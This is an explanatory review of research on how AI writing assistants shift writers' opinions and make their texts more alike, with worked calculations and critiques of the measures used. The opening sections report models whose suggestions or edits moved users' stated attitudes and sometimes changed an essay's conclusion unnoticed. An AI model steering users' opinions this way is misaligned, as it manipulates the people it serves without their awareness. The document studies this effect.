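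The size of the change depended heavily on the instruction. The researchers describe one set of revisions as "minimal edits", but the prompt in their appendix asked the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. On one measure, two of the models moved the essays by 0.24 to 0.35 when given that prompt, and by about 0.04 and 0.05 when asked to revise only the grammar. Grammar edits mostly stayed much closer to the original, though some did alter a conclusion.

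No writer checked these revisions, and there is reason to doubt that people would usually catch a changed argument in their own text. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals and could then edit a paragraph that a model had generated from their input until it reflected their opinion. They changed the paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and usually only slightly, though some of the paragraphs they left alone were presumably accurate.

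### From a shifted average to shared opinions

Williams-Ceci and colleagues write that attitudes "converged towards the AI's position". This means that the average attitude moved closer to the AI's, but not necessarily that people agreed more with one another, which would require a narrower spread of opinions.

Suppose four people rate a policy 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and a model's suggestions favor 5. Each of the three patterns below raises the average by half a point.

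| | Ratings | Average | Gap between extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Everyone moves half a point | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Everyone moves a fifth of the way to 5 | 1.8, 2.6, 3.4, 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Only the two most favorable people move | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 4 |

Opinions converge only if people far from the model's position move more than people close to it. If each person with opinion *x* moves a fraction *k* of the way to the model's position *m*, then:

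new opinion = *x* + *k*(*m* − *x*)

and the spread shrinks to (1 − *k*) times its former size. An average alone cannot show whether this happened.

A rough calculation from the 2023 survey percentages shows little sign that opinions converged within each group. Scoring the answers as −1, 0 and +1 gives a standard deviation of about 0.82 for the control group, 0.81 for people with the favorable assistant and 0.80 for people with the critical one. The averages for the two assistant groups moved in opposite directions, but the spread hardly changed. A three-point scale is too coarse to rule out a small narrowing.

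They also show how much depends on everyone having the same model. If half the writers used the favorable assistant and half the critical one, about 35 percent overall would call social media good and 33 percent would say it was not, almost exactly as in the group that wrote unaided. *Reactive Writers* (2026), an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, found a similar pattern in the subjects people raised. Those with a positive or a critical assistant each covered a narrower range than people writing alone, but the two assisted groups differed from each other. (The researchers judged this partly from a two-dimensional map of the sentences, a method that can distort distances.)

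The models in everyday use probably lean the same way on some subjects and not on others. In the self-driving car test, the three companies' models shifted essays in the same direction, which suggests that switching products would not always help. But models also tend to follow what the writer has already written. GPT-3 did so until Jakesch and colleagues added their second instruction, and GPT-4o began suggesting Indian subjects once the text pointed toward them. A model that matches each writer's own view could reinforce existing differences between writers.

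Opinions also converge less when people who disagree with the suggestions resist them. In the 2023 study, people whose views the suggestions opposed wrote 72 percent of their sentences without help, compared with 59 percent for people whose views the suggestions supported. If the people who disagree most with the suggestions use them least, the gap between the two sides could grow. The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues is better suited to testing this, because the researchers know each person's initial opinion. The analysis would need to compare people with similar initial opinions in the assisted and control groups, since extreme answers tend to move toward the middle when people answer the same question twice, even without assistance.

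Different writers' text could still become more alike while their opinions stay as far apart as before. Researchers such as Padmakumar and He have tested for this similarity in text by comparing essays directly. A shift in opinion can also have political effects without bringing people closer together. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. Many people would have to use models with the same lean, and the change would have to last until they voted.

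## From 2023: whether different writers' texts become more alike

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) tested whether a shared model makes different writers' texts more alike. It compared 300 essays by 38 experienced writers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. The essays answered ten questions from a New York Times series for students, such as what the most important things to learn at school are. In each session, a writer wrote three essays of around 300 words on different questions: one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT.

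GPT-3 is a base model, trained only to predict text. InstructGPT is a feedback-tuned model, meaning that OpenAI trained it further on human judgements of its answers. Earlier research had found that feedback tuning makes a model's output less varied, and Padmakumar and He wanted to know whether people's essays would become less varied too.

Writers pressed the tab key to get five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or reject. They had to request suggestions at least five times per essay and did so about nine times. They accepted a suggestion about 70 percent of the time with either model, and the models supplied about a third of the finished text. Heavier use of one model therefore can't explain a difference between the two.

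### Scoring a group of essays

Padmakumar and He define an essay's homogenization score as its average similarity to the other essays on the same topic. For an essay *d* in a group of *n* essays:

score(*d*) = (sum of the similarities between *d* and each other essay) / (*n* − 1)

Suppose three people answer the same question. The similarity is 0.1 between essays A and B, 0.2 between A and C, and 0.3 between B and C. The scores are:

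A: (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15

B: (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.20

C: (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25

The score for the whole group is the average of the three, 0.20.

To compare what the essays argued, the researchers had GPT-3.5 summarize each one as a list of about seven main points. They measured the similarity of two lists with Rouge-L, which finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. For example, "Students should learn to cook" and "students must learn to cook" share four of their five words in order, so their similarity is 0.8.

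| | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of main points | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Distinct main points, as a share of all | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The similarity score was about 8 percent higher with InstructGPT than for people writing alone. The increase with GPT-3 was a third as large and not statistically significant. (The share of distinct main points depends on how loosely the researchers grouped similar points together, but it was lowest with InstructGPT at every setting they tried.)

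Padmakumar and He's significance test for the similarity scores treats overlapping comparisons as independent, as Agarwal and colleagues' test does. Jo and Raghavan (2026) avoided this weakness in their own writing experiments, reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. Padmakumar and He's finding on distinct main points is safer because they tested it with a method that doesn't assume independence.

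The phrase "keep up with the news" appeared 14 times in the InstructGPT essays and 6 times in those written alone, and "students should learn in school" appeared 11 times with InstructGPT. Many of the most common phrases in the InstructGPT essays reused words from the question, while people writing alone more often repeated general phrases such as "in my opinion the most". Two essays that restate the question will score as more similar even if they answer it differently, so part of the increase in similarity may come from writers introducing the subject in a similar way.

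### Where the similarity came from

Padmakumar and He recorded every keystroke, so they could separate the model's text from the writer's. In the text that people typed themselves, common five-word phrases were about equally frequent whether they wrote with GPT-3, with InstructGPT or without a model. The extra repetition came from text that InstructGPT supplied. The five suggestions it offered at a time were also more alike than GPT-3's, with an average similarity of 0.20 compared with 0.11.

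The evidence that writers' own contributions stayed the same is weaker for arguments. The main points that people wrote themselves were about equally similar in the two assisted groups. But the researchers could not fairly compare these points with those in unaided essays, because an assisted writer supplies only some of an essay's points. Having either model available might have changed people's own arguments in ways that comparing the two assisted groups would not show.

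They also note that repeated use might have effects that a single session doesn't. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) later found some sign of this in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. In their experiment with 496 people, a brief chatbot conversation led participants to adopt some of the chatbot's words, and the effect persisted after an unrelated task.

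People still write more alike when they use models much newer than GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, found this with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Jo and Raghavan found it with GPT-5 Mini. Neither study included a base model, so the results don't show whether feedback tuning is still the reason.

### Shared ideas and a pooled estimate

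A model can also make texts more alike by supplying ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had people write short stories, either alone or after receiving story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with the model's ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the gains were largest for less creative writers. But these stories were also more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer benefits from the model but the stories become less varied as a group.

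Lee (2026) reports in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, a Korean article on this research, that there were 293 writers and 600 raters. Receiving one idea raised the average similarity by 10.7 percent of the range found among unaided stories, and receiving up to five raised it by 8.9 percent, so a longer list of ideas did little to restore variety.

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. The conference version of their analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of *d* = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a random AI-assisted work would have a higher similarity score than a random unaided one about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI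 had no effect.

The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) gives the example of improving public transportation and contrasts it with listing unusual uses for a paperclip. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect in works made outside the laboratory, and signs that people's ideas stayed more alike on later tasks, but both findings rest on only a few studies. Their analysis covers designs and visual art as well as writing, so its average does not estimate the effect of writing assistants alone.

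### Writing outside experiments

An experiment can show that a model makes its users' texts more alike, but the effect on writing in general also depends on how many people use models and how they use them. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for changes in published writing. The final version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, draws on more than 880,000 texts. Its most prominent figure, a 21 to 50 percent reduction in the variance of writing complexity, comes from a much smaller test in which models rewrote existing texts.

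For the before-and-after comparison, Sourati and colleagues collected about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts published since 2018. They scored each text on five features of its vocabulary and grammar, such as the share of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words. Then they calculated the variance, or spread, of each feature among each month's texts. A low variance means that the texts are about equally complex. This is a narrower kind of similarity than Padmakumar and He measured, because two equally complex stories may share no plot or phrases.

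After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variance began to fall, or fell faster, in all three collections. The change was only just statistically significant for news, and the abstracts were already growing more uniform before the release. The researchers also used a detection program to estimate how much of each month's text was AI-written. Estimates from earlier months helped predict the variance for stories and abstracts, but not for news. The result for stories is fragile because it uses 20 months of past values from a series of only 83 months. Even a firm result would show only the order of events. Something else that changed after 2022, such as who was posting, could have made the texts more uniform.

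The rewriting test is better evidence of cause. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro revise them, using instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". The paper's main results cover two instructions, three models and two kinds of text, for a total of 12 comparisons. The variance fell by about a sixth to a half in 11 of them. It rose by about 23 percent in the other, where Llama 3 corrected the abstracts' grammar and syntax. No writer reviewed the revisions, so the test doesn't show how much variety would remain after people rejected or edited the model's wording.

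Rewriting also weakened a text's clues about its author. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to infer traits such as gender, age and personality from the original texts, then tested the programs on the rewritten versions. The programs' scores fell by about 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 where random guessing would score about 0.5 for most traits. The true loss may be smaller, because programs trained on rewritten texts might have found other clues in them.

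### When a similarity score follows text length

Many studies measure similarity with embeddings, the lists of numbers that Agarwal and colleagues used to compare Indian and American essays. Liu and Shu (2026) show in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that the average cosine similarity of a set of texts can change just because the texts get longer or shorter.

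The problem is worst with programs that nobody trained to compare texts. One of these, DeBERTa, produces embeddings that all point in nearly the same direction, so that two random Reddit comments have an average similarity of 0.924 out of a possible 1. As a simplified picture, suppose that every embedding has length 1 and consists of a part *c* in a direction common to all texts, plus a part in a direction of its own. The similarity of two unrelated texts is then:

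similarity = *c* × *c*

If *c* is 0.95, the similarity is 0.90, and if *c* is 0.98, it is 0.96. Longer texts lie closer to the common direction, so their similarity rises even if their content is no more related. Liu and Shu confirmed this by cutting the same 20,000 comments to different lengths. The average similarity was 0.904 when they kept the first 10 words of each comment and 0.968 when they kept the first 150.

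This had misled Liu in an earlier study of two political forums on Reddit, which reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after December 2022 while liberals' changed much less. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about that length. Their similarity score fell as the comments shrank and leveled off when they stopped shrinking. Because Liu had projected the earlier decline forward, the leveling-off looked like a rise.

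Liu and Shu tested this explanation with a length-only placebo. They replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, taken from any group and any month, and repeated the analysis 50 times. The replacements preserved the lengths but mixed up the topics, authors and dates, so an effect that came from what people wrote should have disappeared. The original difference between the two groups was 0.0089, and the placebo still produced an average of 0.0072:

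0.0072 / 0.0089 = 81 percent

When the researchers compared only comments of similar length, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. On two technical question-and-answer sites, answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release. Similarity also rose on the same measure, but the full rise appeared in the placebo as well.

Doshi and Hauser's result held up much better. Liu and Shu reanalyzed the stories with three embedding programs, and with all three, stories written after one AI idea were more alike than unaided stories. The assisted stories were 10 to 17 percent longer, which might have explained the difference under DeBERTa, the program most in doubt. With length controlled, the DeBERTa effect was 0.21 standard deviations and narrowly missed statistical significance.

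These results come from uncentered embeddings. A common remedy for crowded embeddings is to center them, by subtracting the average embedding from each one, and then stretch each remainder back to length 1. When Liu and Shu did this, the assisted stories instead appeared less alike than the unaided ones. The assisted stories lay close to the average, so the subtraction left only small remainders, and stretching these magnified mostly random differences. Measuring distance without the stretching step gave the original finding again.

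Comparisons over time are the most at risk of being distorted by differences in text length, because the length of online texts keeps changing. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies and judged 6 of the 12 that compared periods to be at risk, against 4 of the other 19. The real-world part of de Rooij and Biskjaer's analysis includes such comparisons, which is another reason to treat it as tentative.

Padmakumar and He's main result is fairly reliable. Liu and Shu list the study among those that average embedding similarities, but its main measure was Rouge-L, which compares words directly. Length is also unlikely to explain the gap between the two models, since the InstructGPT essays were slightly shorter than the GPT-3 essays (368 words against 381) but more alike.

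The criticism does not apply directly to Sourati and colleagues' measure of variety either, because they calculated the spread of word and grammar features rather than the similarity of embeddings. But length could affect their measure in another way, because people repeat common words as they write more. A 100-word story might contain 70 different words (70 percent), while a 400-word story by the same person might contain 180 (45 percent). If stories became more uniform in length after 2022, the stories' scores would bunch together even if everyone's style stayed the same. The paper's methods section describes no adjustment for this. A placebo test like Liu and Shu's could check for the effect by replacing each recent story with an older one of the same length and seeing whether the variance still falls.

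### Rewarding originality and adding a second assistant

People in writing experiments often have little reason to make their text stand out. Jo and Raghavan ran two experiments that gave some participants a reason. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group wrote alone, and half could chat freely with GPT-5 Mini. The researchers also promised half of the participants a bonus if their writing was among the most original, and the other half a bonus if it met a standard of technical quality.

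Among people who used the model for the camera pitches, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied texts on six of seven embedding measures. The stories mostly showed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant. The reward did not restore all the variety found among people writing alone, and the rewarded texts had slightly lower technical quality.

Most participants asked the model for a complete draft at some point, and these drafts were very similar. Many stories opened with "I woke up in". People then edited away much of the similarity. Those rewarded for originality kept less of the model's text. In their camera pitches, typically 67 percent of three-word sequences came from the model, compared with 87 percent for people rewarded for quality. Story writers who kept little of the model's text were about as varied as people who wrote without it. But they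 chose how much to keep, so they may have been more independent writers to begin with.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a second assistant helps. Their analysis covers 247 people who each wrote an argumentative and a creative piece, with about five minutes per piece. Some wrote alone, some received short comments from either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and some received comments from both models in different roles. For argumentative essays, one model raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence.

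The average similarity of the main ideas was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant, but the difference between one assistant and two was not (*p* = 0.065), so it is still uncertain whether adding a second assistant reduces similarity. People wrote better essays with one or two assistants than alone, though those with two more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

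If the second assistant did help, the reason could be the different model or the different role. The people with one assistant were divided between the two companies' models, and their ideas were still more alike than those of people writing alone. Dolan also describes research by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who gave creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people and found that the chatbots' answers were more alike than the people's. Both findings suggest that the roles mattered more than the choice of models. Researchers could test this by giving some writers two different models with the same general role, and others a single model that plays both specialized roles.
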